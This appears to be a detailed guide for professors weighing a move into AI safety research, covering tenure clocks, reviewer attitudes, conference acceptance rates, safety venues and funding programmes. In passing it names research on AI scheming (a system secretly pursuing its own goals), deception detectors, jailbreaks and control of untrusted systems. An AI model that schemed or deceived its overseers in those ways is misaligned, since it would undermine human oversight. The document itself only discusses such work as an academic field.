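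She can't expect extra time on the tenure clock. Michigan lets assistant professors exclude up to two years for childbirth, caring for dependants or medical leave, but it doesn't list changing subject as a reason. A longer dip would narrow the gap between the two cases, because the late mover's third bad year would fall after her file had closed. For the same reason, a professor in year 5 might do best to submit her file before moving. After that, American University lets candidates report new acceptances only for papers already in the file, so a slow start on safety wouldn't appear. If the committee turned her down, though, she would have to look for a job in the middle of the move.

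### Should an assistant professor wait for tenure?

The usual advice to assistant professors is to stay mainstream until they have tenure. Universities justify tenure partly as a way to encourage riskier work. The University of Minnesota's *Faculty Tenure* (2020) calls it essential for encouraging "risk-taking inquiry at the frontiers of knowledge", which describes work in a new, contested field well.

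Professors' behavior after tenure seems to support waiting until then to move. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?*, the business school's own account of the PNAS study that originated there, reports that about two-thirds took up at least one new topic within five years of tenure. Their work became more novel, but they produced fewer hits. Their most-cited paper typically came before tenure, even after adjusting for age. Output after tenure usually held up in lab-based fields such as biology and chemistry but fell substantially in mathematics and sociology. A machine learning group depends on students and grants much as a biology lab does, so its output might hold up too, though that is a guess.

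To separate tenure from ageing, Tripodi and colleagues compared people at the same career age who had won tenure in different years, and researchers in systems with and without tenure. The changes were linked to tenure rather than age. This doesn't show what would have happened if the same people had changed direction earlier, and taking up one new topic is a much smaller change than moving a whole lab. The result does fit Hill's finding that the citation penalty applies to senior scientists too.

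The main argument against waiting is that the field will keep growing. By Silva's count, an assistant professor who started in 2020 and waited five years would have found nearly 40 times as many safety papers a year at the main conferences. She would have missed the chance to be early, though many more people would have been able to write her letters. Krueger's point about timelines applies here too, so the argument is stronger for people who expect human-level AI sooner.

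Waiting also makes the eventual move larger, because each year the professor recruits more students for the old subject, wins more grants for it and becomes better known in it. If her chances resemble those at Michigan, she has a 25% to 40% chance of not having tenure at her university after ten years. If she waits and then leaves for a company, she will have spent those years on work she thought less important.

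The case for waiting is therefore much better in year 4 than in year 1. A professor with two years left gives up little by finishing the old programme, and she avoids moving at the worst time. A new professor would have to postpone the work for five years or more to avoid a dip that would do her comparatively little harm. The case for moving early is weaker if her department would never support the subject, since being early wouldn't help her. The choice also depends on how bad a denial would be for her. Machine learning professors usually have good outside options, and a Harvard psychologist who has studied tenure decisions told Physics Today that professors who get tenure and those who don't are equally happy five years later.

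### Outside the United States

The six-year tenure clock is mostly North American. Canadian universities usually decide on tenure around the fifth or sixth year. Some also have teaching tracks, and the University of Windsor's *Criteria for Renewal, Tenure & Promotion* (2023) gives computer scientists on that track separate standards. A change of research topic would presumably matter much less on a teaching track.

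Britain ended tenure for new appointments in 1988. A new lecturer typically serves about three years of probation, with agreed targets for research, teaching and funding, and then gets an open-ended contract. Probation is shorter than the American tenure track, so she can move her group into AI safety sooner. But the contract protects her less than American tenure would, because the university can make staff redundant, and a group without grants is an obvious one to cut.

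Tenure systems in continental Europe vary widely. A French *maître de conférences* normally becomes a permanent civil servant after about a year and is then largely free to change subject. In Germany, many researchers spend years on fixed-term contracts before they get a professorship, often at a different university. German law has generally limited such contracts to six years before the doctorate and six after it. The people who judge a change of topic there often don't know the candidate and are hiring for a chair in a named subject, so someone who works between two fields may not fit a post in either. Some universities in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands also offer tenure tracks closer to the American kind.

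### What is known about safety researchers' own cases

Nobody appears to have published a count of tenure decisions for professors known for safety work. The visible successes are weak evidence about moving a lab before tenure. Stuart Russell had held tenure for many years when he founded his centre at Berkeley. Krueger was already worried about existential risk when Cambridge hired him, so his interests didn't prevent him from getting an academic job, but he wasn't asking a committee to accept a change of direction.

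Failed cases would be hard to find even if there were many. The National Research Council's *Gender Differences in Tenure and Promotion* (2010) notes that the decision-making may become public only when someone sues. Candidates can also withdraw before a decision, and the University of Minnesota's *Procedures for Reviewing Candidates for Tenure and/or Promotion* has a section on doing so. People who are turned down often don't learn why. The University of Chicago denied the cosmologist Sean Carroll tenure in 2006, and he suspects that writing a textbook counted against him but says he doesn't really know. A professor who was denied tenure after moving into AI safety might be just as unsure whether the cause was the subject, the dip in papers or something else.

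## Do reviewers and colleagues hold safety work against its authors?

Conference reviewers judge a professor's safety papers before any tenure committee sees them, and some reviewers may dislike the subject. A rejection alone is poor evidence of that, because the large machine learning conferences reject roughly three in four submissions on any topic. Recent acceptance figures give little sign that safety papers do worse than average, although none of the figures isolates safety research cleanly. Safety researchers say prejudice against their work was real until a few years ago but has since faded. Much of the remaining criticism concerns the field's methods and its social circle.

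### Three different complaints

A reviewer can object that the danger a paper addresses is speculative, that its methods are weak, or that it doesn't fit any literature the reviewer knows. In the invented case of the professor whose paper on deception took a year to get published, one reviewer doubted the threat and another wanted comparisons with methods the group didn't know. Only the doubt about the threat could reflect prejudice against safety work, and whether it does depends on what the paper claimed.

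Suppose the group had built a detector that flags when a language model's answer contradicts information in its internal activity. Whether the detector works doesn't depend on whether the reviewer expects AI systems to deceive people, so rejecting it as science fiction is unfair. But if the paper claims that a test on today's models predicts the behavior of far more capable ones, the reviewer is right to ask for evidence. ICLR reviewers also score a paper's contribution, so a reviewer who thinks a danger is remote can in good faith give a sound paper a low score. Groups that argue that a danger exists, instead of measuring something, have an especially hard time. NeurIPS accepted only 40 of the 496 papers it considered for its first position paper track, about 8%.

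Criticism of weak methods is ordinary in any subject. Newcomers can expect more of it because they know the field's literature less well than their reviewers do.

When reviewers can't tell which research area a paper belongs to, its reviews depend more on luck. Its authors can explain where it belongs, but they can't choose who reviews it. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* that each topic has a different group of reviewers, with only some overlap. A paper on hidden goals in language models could go to people who study interpretability, reinforcement learning or security, and each group would expect different comparisons.

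### What the acceptance rates show

ICLR (2026) reports accepting 27.4% of 19,525 submissions this year. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) puts the main track's acceptance rate at 24.5% of 21,575. CSPaper's forum post *ICML 2025 Review Controversies Spark Academic Debate* puts ICML's at 26.9% of 12,107. None of the three gives a rate by subject.

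Outsiders can work out acceptance rates by subject only for ICLR, which publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. NeurIPS lets authors decide whether to make reviews public, and few do so after a rejection. When Xu and colleagues tried to audit NeurIPS 2024, they found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones, so they drew no conclusions.

The ICLR data cover 50,289 papers from 2021 to 2026, sorted into topics by title and abstract. They exclude papers withdrawn before getting three reviews, so the overall acceptance rate for 2026 is slightly higher than the official one. Of the topics reported in detail, the closest to AI safety is hallucination mitigation, which is work to stop language models from inventing facts.

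In 2025, ICLR accepted 16 of the 39 papers on hallucination mitigation (41.0%), compared with 32.2% of all papers. At the average rate it would have accepted 12 or 13, and a difference of three or four papers could easily be chance. In 2026 it accepted 31 of 108, the same number the average rate would have given. Papers on this topic therefore did about as well as papers overall.

A professor thinking of moving should also compare the new topic with the one she would leave. These are some of the rates that Xu and colleagues report:

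| Topic at ICLR | Papers in 2026 | Accepted in 2025 | Accepted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 18,790 | 32.2% | 28.5% |
| Language models as judges of other models' output | 230 | 41.7% | 29.1% |
| Hallucination mitigation | 108 | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| Language model agents | 318 | 29.9% | 26.1% |
| Semantic segmentation (labelling each part of an image) | 96 | 34.0% | 25.0% |
| Graph neural networks | 444 | 28.6% | 19.8% |
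| Convolutional networks (long the standard tool of computer vision) | 168 | 20.6% | 16.1% |

Of ten average papers on convolutional networks, between one and two would have been accepted in 2026, compared with nearly three of ten on hallucination mitigation. A vision professor who switches topics can't count on that gain, because the rates describe everyone who submits on a topic, including people who know it well. The advantage of fashionable topics is also shrinking. The ten fastest-growing topics that Xu and colleagues identified had acceptance rates 8.3 percentage points above the conference average in 2025 and 4.0 points above it in 2026.

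Acceptance rates still differed by topic when reviewers gave the same scores. Among 2026 papers that averaged about 5 out of 10, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.2 percentage points. For a student who submits five such papers, the expected difference is about a third of an acceptance. Xu and colleagues don't call this bias, because reviewers in different areas may use the scale differently. The area chairs who recommend decisions may also know things the scores leave out.

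### Why ICLR's safety area can't settle the question

ICLR authors choose an area for their own papers, and one call for papers lists "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" as an option. This is presumably the area that Xu and colleagues label "Societal/Fairness", which ICLR used only in 2024 and which was among the three most disadvantaged in their data. That result is the least favourable for safety authors, but Xu and colleagues warn that it may partly reflect unclear definitions, and it doesn't show whether the safety papers or the fairness papers did badly.

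The current area combines alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations. A forum user called root counted 1,512 submissions to it, 7.7% of the total, in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*. One was about federated learning, a way to train a model on several owners' data without pooling it, which few people would call safety research. Interpretability has its own area, with 689 submissions, and a study of dangerous behaviour in a new language model could just as well be submitted under foundation models, the largest area.

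Mixing sources makes the problem worse. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) counts 225 language-model papers on safety, jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) or red-teaming, and 503 on alignment or related training methods. These appear to be accepted papers. Dividing 225 by the 1,512 submissions gives 15%, well below the conference average, and adding the alignment papers gives 48%, far above it. Neither is an acceptance rate, because the blog's themes overlap and many of its papers probably came from other areas.

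Reviewers at the main conferences now accept more than a thousand safety papers a year, so there is no general refusal to publish the subject. The steep rise in accepted papers doesn't show whether reviewers are harder on safety work, though, because the count leaves out rejected papers. For the rarest topics, such as scheming and control of untrusted systems, so few papers are accepted that reviewers could be hostile without it showing in the totals.

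The reviews themselves would be better evidence. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) describes 48 papers on AI safety and alignment from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, assembled to test automated reviewing. There were substantial scientific reasons against 22 of the 24 rejected papers, but the researchers chose such cases deliberately, so that isn't a typical rate. They were separating scientific reasons from formatting problems, so it's unclear how many reviewers objected to the idea that AI is dangerous.

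### Do AI researchers think safety matters?

Surveys give a rough idea of how many reviewers would doubt a safety paper's motivation. In 2023, AI Impacts, which focuses on existential risk, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in major AI venues, a group close to the population that reviews papers. According to DailyAI, about 70% thought safety research should be a higher priority than it was.

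In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In June and July 2024 they surveyed people who had posted AI papers on arXiv and analyzed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk and 4.0% about alignment and control. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), careless or mistaken use (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

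Both results can be right. No worry got more than 11%, so existential risk did less badly than its figure suggests, and someone whose main worry is fraud may still want more alignment research. The AI Impacts question was also about reducing risks from AI in general, and many respondents may have had bias or misuse in mind. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters by asking them for the probability of human extinction. Their own question is of limited use here because it measures what people worry about most, not what research they respect. Only 7.6% of those invited responded, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply.

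For an academic choosing a safety topic, the 2024 answers show which motivations will sound familiar. A paper on how criminals could misuse a model addresses one of the most common worries in the field, whereas few researchers rank a model that hides its goals as their top worry. One respondent who worried about harmful uses specifically said that "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" was not the concern.

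Scepticism about advanced AI is common enough that most authors will meet it. In the same survey, 24% disagreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. If 24% of reviewers also disagreed and conferences assigned them at random, 56% of papers with three reviewers would get at least one sceptic. The real figure for safety papers is probably lower because conferences match reviewers to topics, and doubting that general AI is inevitable doesn't make someone hostile. But 10% of the doubters named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who think general AI is inevitable. A reviewer with that worry might well read a paper on distant risks as more hype.

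Both surveys took place before the 2026 incidents involving AI agents, so they can't show whether those incidents changed any minds in university departments.

### From fringe to fashionable

Krueger remembered alignment as "very fringe", and Saphra drew a comparison with religious recruitment. The suspicion they described went beyond the topic, partly to where the work appeared. Many alignment researchers published on LessWrong, a forum for a community interested in rationality. Krueger wrote there that the community had endorsed arguments with unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". He thought established academics concluded that its members were on "mount stupid", the point at which people know little but feel certain.

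Safety researchers also stayed away from conferences partly by choice. Transformer cites a 2023 post in which Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in machine learning venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. None of these reasons involves hostile reviewers. A professor who moves into safety already knows how to write machine learning papers, an advantage that many people in the field lacked.

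Saphra also says that academia "is not hurting for students" who want to do safety research. A training programme that pairs early-career researchers with safety mentors had about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier. Saphra was about to become a professor at Boston University when Transformer quoted her, which suggests that interpretability, at least, is no obstacle to being hired. But she and Krueger are both successful, and someone whose career had suffered because of safety work might give a different account. Students' enthusiasm is also weak evidence of what the senior colleagues who vote on tenure think, since they may have formed their opinion of the field ten years ago.

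The popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, has also brought complaints. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to the field, who they say "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. This is ordinary criticism, and it is fair where it is true. A language-processing professor who moves into interpretability is unlikely to deserve it, since she already knows the neglected methods, but a vision professor could easily make the same mistake.

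Colleagues may also suspect that someone has moved for the money or the students. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for advisers had pushed some language-processing academics to embrace mechanistic interpretability. The field has critics within safety too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided", and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on it. A professor who picks a subject because it is fashionable could find that the people writing her tenure letters five years later have lost interest in it.

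### Is the field too insular?

Transformer describes AI safety as a small circle of people who fund, employ and befriend one another, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Many of its donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The same few donors pay for much of the training of new researchers. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, hired staff from both AI companies and organisations linked to effective altruism. Transformer worries that people this close to each other will settle on a few ideas and mistake agreement for truth. Transformer had little reason to exaggerate the problem, since its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is the best known of these donors.

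A group of researchers has made a similar case about studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compare this work with research on ape language some 50 years ago, when confirmation bias and insularity misled well-meaning scientists. They observe that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that these authors already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics take the risk seriously and want more rigorous experiments. A lab from another part of machine learning could help, because readers would have less reason to suspect it of wanting a particular answer.

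Silva and Oduro criticise the field from the side of AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination. They call the safety community insular and, drawing on work by Gebru and Torres, trace its ideas back to eugenics. By their count, 78% of ethics papers mention direct harm to society, compared with 11% of safety papers. That gap is partly a result of their method, in which a language model assigned each paper to a single category from its title and abstract. The definition of ethics already covered harms to people and groups, so a safety paper that focused on discrimination would probably have been classed as ethics. Even if the safety community's ideas do trace back to eugenics, that can't show that a particular experiment is wrong. The claim may still affect a professor's standing with colleagues who work on fairness, some of whom might sit on her tenure committee.

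Defenders reply that a small network works quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in machine learning is also unreliable, and some overworked reviewers now have ChatGPT write their reviews. Close ties are common in other academic fields too, where researchers often marry each other. Federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so many organisations turned to donors who would fund it.

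The field also extends beyond its best-known circle. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large multidisciplinary research indexes and added work they found through 11 influential papers, for a total of 383 papers on AI safety. Many of the researchers who wrote them may never have used LessWrong or taken a donor's money.

The argument that peer review is too slow suits a nonprofit better than a university lab, because a professor up for tenure needs reviewed papers however long they take. She can answer much of the criticism that safety research is insular by doing her normal job, which includes publishing at conferences and working with people from other fields. Ties to a few donors are harder to avoid if those donors fund her students.

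## Which new workshops, conference tracks and journals count on a CV?

Since 2022, academics in AI safety have gained a conference, several special tracks, a journal and regular workshops. Departments give full credit for few of these. In a hiring or tenure case, a main-track paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR still counts for more than a paper in almost any venue created by the safety field. Workshops are useful mainly for meeting people who can judge a newcomer's work.

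### Before 2022

The main conferences already accepted safety papers that looked like ordinary machine learning. ML Safety Newsletter's *MLSN 3 NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup* describes a paper that compares how two kinds of image-recognition network handle unfamiliar or manipulated pictures. A computer vision professor could have written that paper without leaving her field. Security researchers also had their own outlets. The *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (AISec) met in 2025, so the series began long before chatbots became a safety concern.

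Work on deceptive or uncontrollable AI had few refereed venues, and much of it appeared on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. The people who built the Alignment Forum thought a website could review ideas faster and more thoroughly than the conference or journal they might have started two decades earlier. This suited readers in the field, but academics could not list their posts as refereed publications.

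### Workshops at the big conferences

In 2022, NeurIPS hosted a workshop on ML safety, which its organisers believed was the first at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk. A place on the NeurIPS programme gave the subject some respectability, but not much. The conference accepted 63 of 106 workshop proposals that year (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*). Each workshop's organisers choose their own papers, usually much less strictly than the main track's reviewers do.

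Similar workshops now run regularly. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, a list of calls for papers, includes two for ICML 2026, one on mechanistic interpretability and one on aligning AI with diverse social values. The alignment workshop is non-archival and takes position papers and work in progress.

A few workshops publish formal proceedings. SAFE-ML, a 2026 workshop on topics such as privacy, robustness and interpretability, puts its accepted papers in the IEEE's digital library. Publishing in an archival workshop like this can be worse for a CV than presenting at a non-archival one, because conferences commonly refuse papers that overlap with work in published proceedings. A group that publishes its best result this way may be unable to send it anywhere more prestigious. After a non-archival workshop, the group can still submit the full paper to a main conference.

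### Conferences and special tracks

The new venue closest to a traditional conference is the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). It first met in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023 and met for the fourth time in Munich in March 2026. Its topics include attacks on models, defences, privacy, fairness and interpretability, so it suits security and robustness groups better than researchers who study scheming by AI models.

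The call for papers for IEEE SaTML 2025, the *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a review process familiar to any computer science department. Reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. Two of them read it first, and the chairs reject it early if they see no path to acceptance. The remaining papers go through a discussion between authors and reviewers, and the organisers invite a few authors to make major revisions. Accepted papers appear in formal IEEE proceedings.

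SaTML also reviews papers quickly. For the 2025 meeting, authors submitted by 27 September and had a decision by 12 December. The hypothetical professor whose deception paper NeurIPS rejected in September waited for the next big conference, but SaTML could have given her an answer five months earlier. However, she would have had only days to revise, and SaTML requires authors to attach the reviews from a paper's last rejection and explain how they responded. She might have persuaded new reviewers that the first ones were wrong about the threat, but she wouldn't have had time to run the missing comparisons.

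Established security conferences are harder to get into and count for more on a CV. NDSS Symposium's *NDSS 2025 FullStatistics* (2025) gives an acceptance rate of 16.1%, well below the rate at the big machine learning conferences. AI security was the largest topic among both accepted and rejected papers, but it was not one of the two topics with the highest acceptance rates. NDSS Symposium accepted 265 papers for 2026, including one on jailbreak attacks and defences. A group that studies how people misuse language models can therefore publish at conferences where security professors already publish and which committees already know.

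AAAI, a large general AI conference, has a separate track for alignment. According to AAAI, full papers for the 2026 track were due by 1 August 2025, and the organisers announced early rejections on 12 September and final decisions on 8 November. Papers in such a track carry the name of a well-known conference. Their reviewers are also more likely to accept that alignment is worth studying, so a newcomer is less likely to face that objection than in a main track.

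ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. These tracks suit researchers who want to argue for what the field should do. The NeurIPS track is hard to get into, with an acceptance rate of 8%. ICML publishes position papers in its proceedings, but committees may read them differently from research papers. SaTML also takes position papers and requires their titles to begin with "Position:", so even someone skimming the CV will see the distinction. One position paper can help explain a change of direction, but a publication record made up of them would look thin for someone hired to do experiments.

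The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. The conference brings together technical researchers and people from ethics and policy. A computer science committee is unlikely to have heard of it. Authors who need a paper there to count on their CV should check each year's call for papers to see whether accepted papers go into formal proceedings.

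### A journal for alignment

Alignment research now has its own archival journal. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that *The Alignment Journal* was open for submissions. Its senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year, sits on its advisory board. Its website listed four papers under review, two of them still without reviewers, so it is far too early to calculate an acceptance rate.

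The Alignment Journal is narrower than its name suggests. Its editors want claims that would survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They will normally reject without review benchmark papers, attacks and defences that ignore theory, and interpretability results that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. A vision group would probably write these kinds of paper first. The journal looks much more useful to learning theorists, game theorists and statisticians, whose theoretical work the main conferences may undervalue.

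The journal's review process could help in a tenure case. When the editors accept a paper, they plan to publish the reviewers' names by default, along with a "reviewer abstract", usually one to three paragraphs on the paper's strengths, its caveats and how it relates to earlier work. A historian on a university-wide committee could read this to learn what a specialist thinks of the paper, but would also see its weaknesses. Authors who can't agree on the wording can withdraw the paper, but then they lose the publication.

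The Alignment Journal also pays its reviewers. Under one possible schedule, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, and double that for an excellent review. The reviewer would get another $100 for each week the review came in before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The organisers tried a simpler scheme for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at about $850 a paper. They acknowledge that outsiders may see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.

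Nobody yet knows how committees will treat the journal. Jess Riedel, one of its managing editors, worried in a forum discussion that "even a slight perception of softness" could damage it early on. Donors to AI safety paid for its first year. If the journal lasts and rejects many submissions, an article published there in 2026 may count for more in 2031 than it does now. That would help a professor at the start of her tenure clock more than one who is about to go up for review.

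### Why ten workshop papers can weigh less than one main-track paper

A hiring committee may receive hundreds of applications for one post and can't read every paper, so its members look for venues they know. Large conferences accept roughly one in four main-track submissions, while workshop papers are usually shorter and more lightly reviewed. The Alignment Journal raises the same problem for safety researchers, saying that workshops have poor quality filters and "do not provide formal publications for career progression".

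CSRankings, a website that many North American departments watch, ranks computer science departments by their professors' papers at a fixed list of selective conferences. It splits the credit for each paper equally among the authors, so if a professor writes a main-track paper with three students, her department gets a quarter of a point. Workshop papers and articles in new journals don't count. A careful committee wouldn't use CSRankings to judge a person, but a chair who wants the department to rise in the ranking has a reason to notice where its professors publish.

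The h-index ignores where papers appeared. A researcher has an h-index of 10 if 10 of her papers have at least 10 citations each. Someone with only ten workshop papers, each cited 10 times, therefore has an h-index of 10, while someone with a single main-track paper cited 500 times has an h-index of 1. A professor who moves from vision into safety keeps the h-index she has from her vision papers, since it can't fall, but her new work may be slow to raise it. If her h-index is 20, a safety paper can't raise it until that paper has more than 20 citations.

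A candidate with ten workshop papers will not necessarily do better with a committee that ignores paper counts. If the committee follows the advice to judge candidates on their three to five best works, she has to choose hers from short papers that no selective venue has accepted, and someone will ask why none of them became a full paper. Two or three workshop papers look better beside a main-track paper on the same subject, because they show the earlier work that led to it.

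### What a workshop is good for

The main benefit of a workshop for a newcomer is readers who know the subject. In the invented case, a reviewer wanted comparisons with methods the group had never come across. Someone at a deception workshop would probably have named those methods, and the group could have run the comparisons before submitting to NeurIPS.

Workshop comments can arrive too late to improve a conference submission. The deadline for ICML's 2026 alignment workshop was 3 May, and full papers for NeurIPS were due on 6 May. A group that sent the same work to both would get the workshop's comments after the NeurIPS deadline, though perhaps in time to answer the NeurIPS reviewers. A professor who wants comments before submitting has to choose a workshop several months ahead of the conference.

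Workshops also help with external letters, the part of a tenure case that a recent move into AI safety damages most. A safety researcher who has seen a professor present and discussed her work with her can write about more than her papers. But many departments won't accept letters from recent co-authors, so an untenured professor has reason not to write a paper with every senior researcher she meets.

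Some of the most useful meetings don't accept papers. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, runs invitation-only Alignment Workshops that bring senior academics together with safety researchers from companies and nonprofits, often in the same city as a big machine learning conference so the academics are already there. An invitation adds almost nothing to a CV, but for a professor whose contacts are all in computer vision, two days with the people who will referee her papers may be worth more than a workshop poster. Getting invited is hard before anyone in the field knows her, though an introduction from a colleague or a decent preprint probably helps.

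SaTML gives some of the same benefits along with a formal publication. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) lists Konrad Rieck and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University as the 2026 program chairs. Even a conservative department will accept letters from professors like these, which isn't always true of letters from researchers at companies.

### Forum posts and preprints

Safety researchers read preprints and forum posts as soon as they appear. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time a conference meets, people have usually already seen its big papers on Twitter. He thinks this weakens the incentive to publish at conferences. A professor up for tenure still has that incentive, and forum posts count even less toward tenure than preprints do.

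Even the new journal requires every submission to be on a recognised preprint server, such as arXiv or SSRN, and a forum post doesn't normally qualify. Professors can't automatically post on the Alignment Forum, even if they work on alignment professionally. Moderators expect new members to earn the trust of existing ones, for example through good posts on LessWrong.

Publishing outside peer review is faster. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described to Transformer how someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel about writing papers: "We can't be standing around writing." Discussion on these forums can be detailed and fair, and strangers sometimes find a mistake in an afternoon that three conference reviewers would have missed. Formal review can also reject an idea too early. If nobody has worked out how to test a new worry about AI, requiring proofs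 or careful experiments keeps it from being published, and the progress lost this way is invisible.

The scrutiny is uneven. A famous post may get a hundred careful comments, while an ordinary one gets three, none from an expert. Experts have little reason to spend a day reviewing a post when no institution gives them credit for it. The problem is worse inside companies, because employers decide what researchers can release. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar there was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about the downsides.

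Conference review also helps answer the criticism that AI safety research is insular, which should matter to anyone who wants a regulator or a sceptical computer scientist to act on a result.

A group can combine the two kinds of publishing by posting an early idea, seeing whether anyone finds a flaw in it, putting a preprint online and then submitting the full paper to a conference. Conferences usually allow this. The posts attract readers and sometimes students who want to join the group. The risk is that the group never submits the paper, which is tempting when praise arrives within hours and reviews take four months. An assistant professor who does this for three years could be well known on the Alignment Forum but have no safety papers that her department counts.

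## Who pays for university safety research, and how hard is the money to win?

Since 2022, governments and AI companies have joined a few foundations in paying for university safety research, mostly through one-off calls that have now closed. The call with the best public data on success rates, the UK-led Alignment Project, funded 60 of more than 800 applications, or about one in 13. Ordinary NSF computing grants have been easier to win, though the gap has probably narrowed this year.

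### Government programmes

The main American public programme was NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It offered US universities and nonprofits $20 million over two years, enough for about nine awards a year. Small projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and large ones up to $1.5 million over four. Applicants wrote a 15-page project description, and nobody could join more than one proposal per deadline. NSF has since archived the call.

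The NSF programme suited some newcomers to safety much better than others. NSF wanted work on systems that fail silently, including those "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central worry in alignment. But it excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a group that studied jailbreaks had to look elsewhere for funding. In the first round, NSF spent $10.9 million on 11 projects. Only two of the 11 summaries are clearly about generative AI. Most of the others concern robots, self-driving cars, power systems or reinforcement learning, so a robotics professor could have won a grant without changing research area.

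Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave NSF $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the programme's money. The winners still received federal grants from NSF, which should satisfy a department like Boston University's that expects a federally funded project.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run several grant programmes. Its Systemic Safety Grants started with £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million, and paid up to £200,000 a project, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. AISI chose 20 projects. Its Challenge Fund then offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits in any country until it closed in August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site.

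The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research in Britain, has a more mathematical programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams that include experts in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification. ARIA still listed the programme's funding as open in September 2026. The programme suits theorists but is a poor fit for most vision groups.

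The Canadian AI Safety Institute provided up to $1 million for Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, a British-led funding call. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, handled the money.

### Foundations and companies

Coefficient Giving is probably the largest philanthropic funder of technical safety research. Its $40 million call for proposals in 2025 began with a 300-word expression of interest. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, contributed to the Alignment Project and ran its own call in 2026. FAR.AI makes grants by nomination, so a professor can't simply apply, and it helps to have met the people who make nominations, perhaps at a workshop.

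Smaller funders can be easier to fit into a PI's year. Foresight Institute accepts applications for its *Secure AI Grant* all year, with quarterly deadlines, and aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline. Individuals, teams and organisations can apply, but only in four focus areas.

OpenAI announced $10 million of Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project. Thinking Machines gives academics credits to use its service, which adapts existing models to new tasks.

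The four programmes below show how much eligibility and award sizes vary. All four have closed.

| Programme | Who could apply | Size of one award |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US universities and nonprofits | Up to $1.5 million |
| AISI Challenge Fund | Universities and nonprofits in any country | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country | £50,000 to £1 million |
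| Superalignment Fast Grants | Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals | $100,000 to $2 million |

### The Alignment Project in detail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, foundations and companies, and gave applicants six weeks to apply. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute wanted researchers from many fields, including people who had never considered alignment.

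The first-stage form was short, with up to 500 words for the problem and approach, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed the five most relevant research outputs by themselves and their collaborators. A computer vision professor with no safety papers could fill part of that list by adding a safety researcher as a collaborator.

In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. It accepted projects on vision models if they mattered for AI safety, so a computer vision lab could apply with the models it already knew. This is one of the easier ways for such a lab to start safety research.

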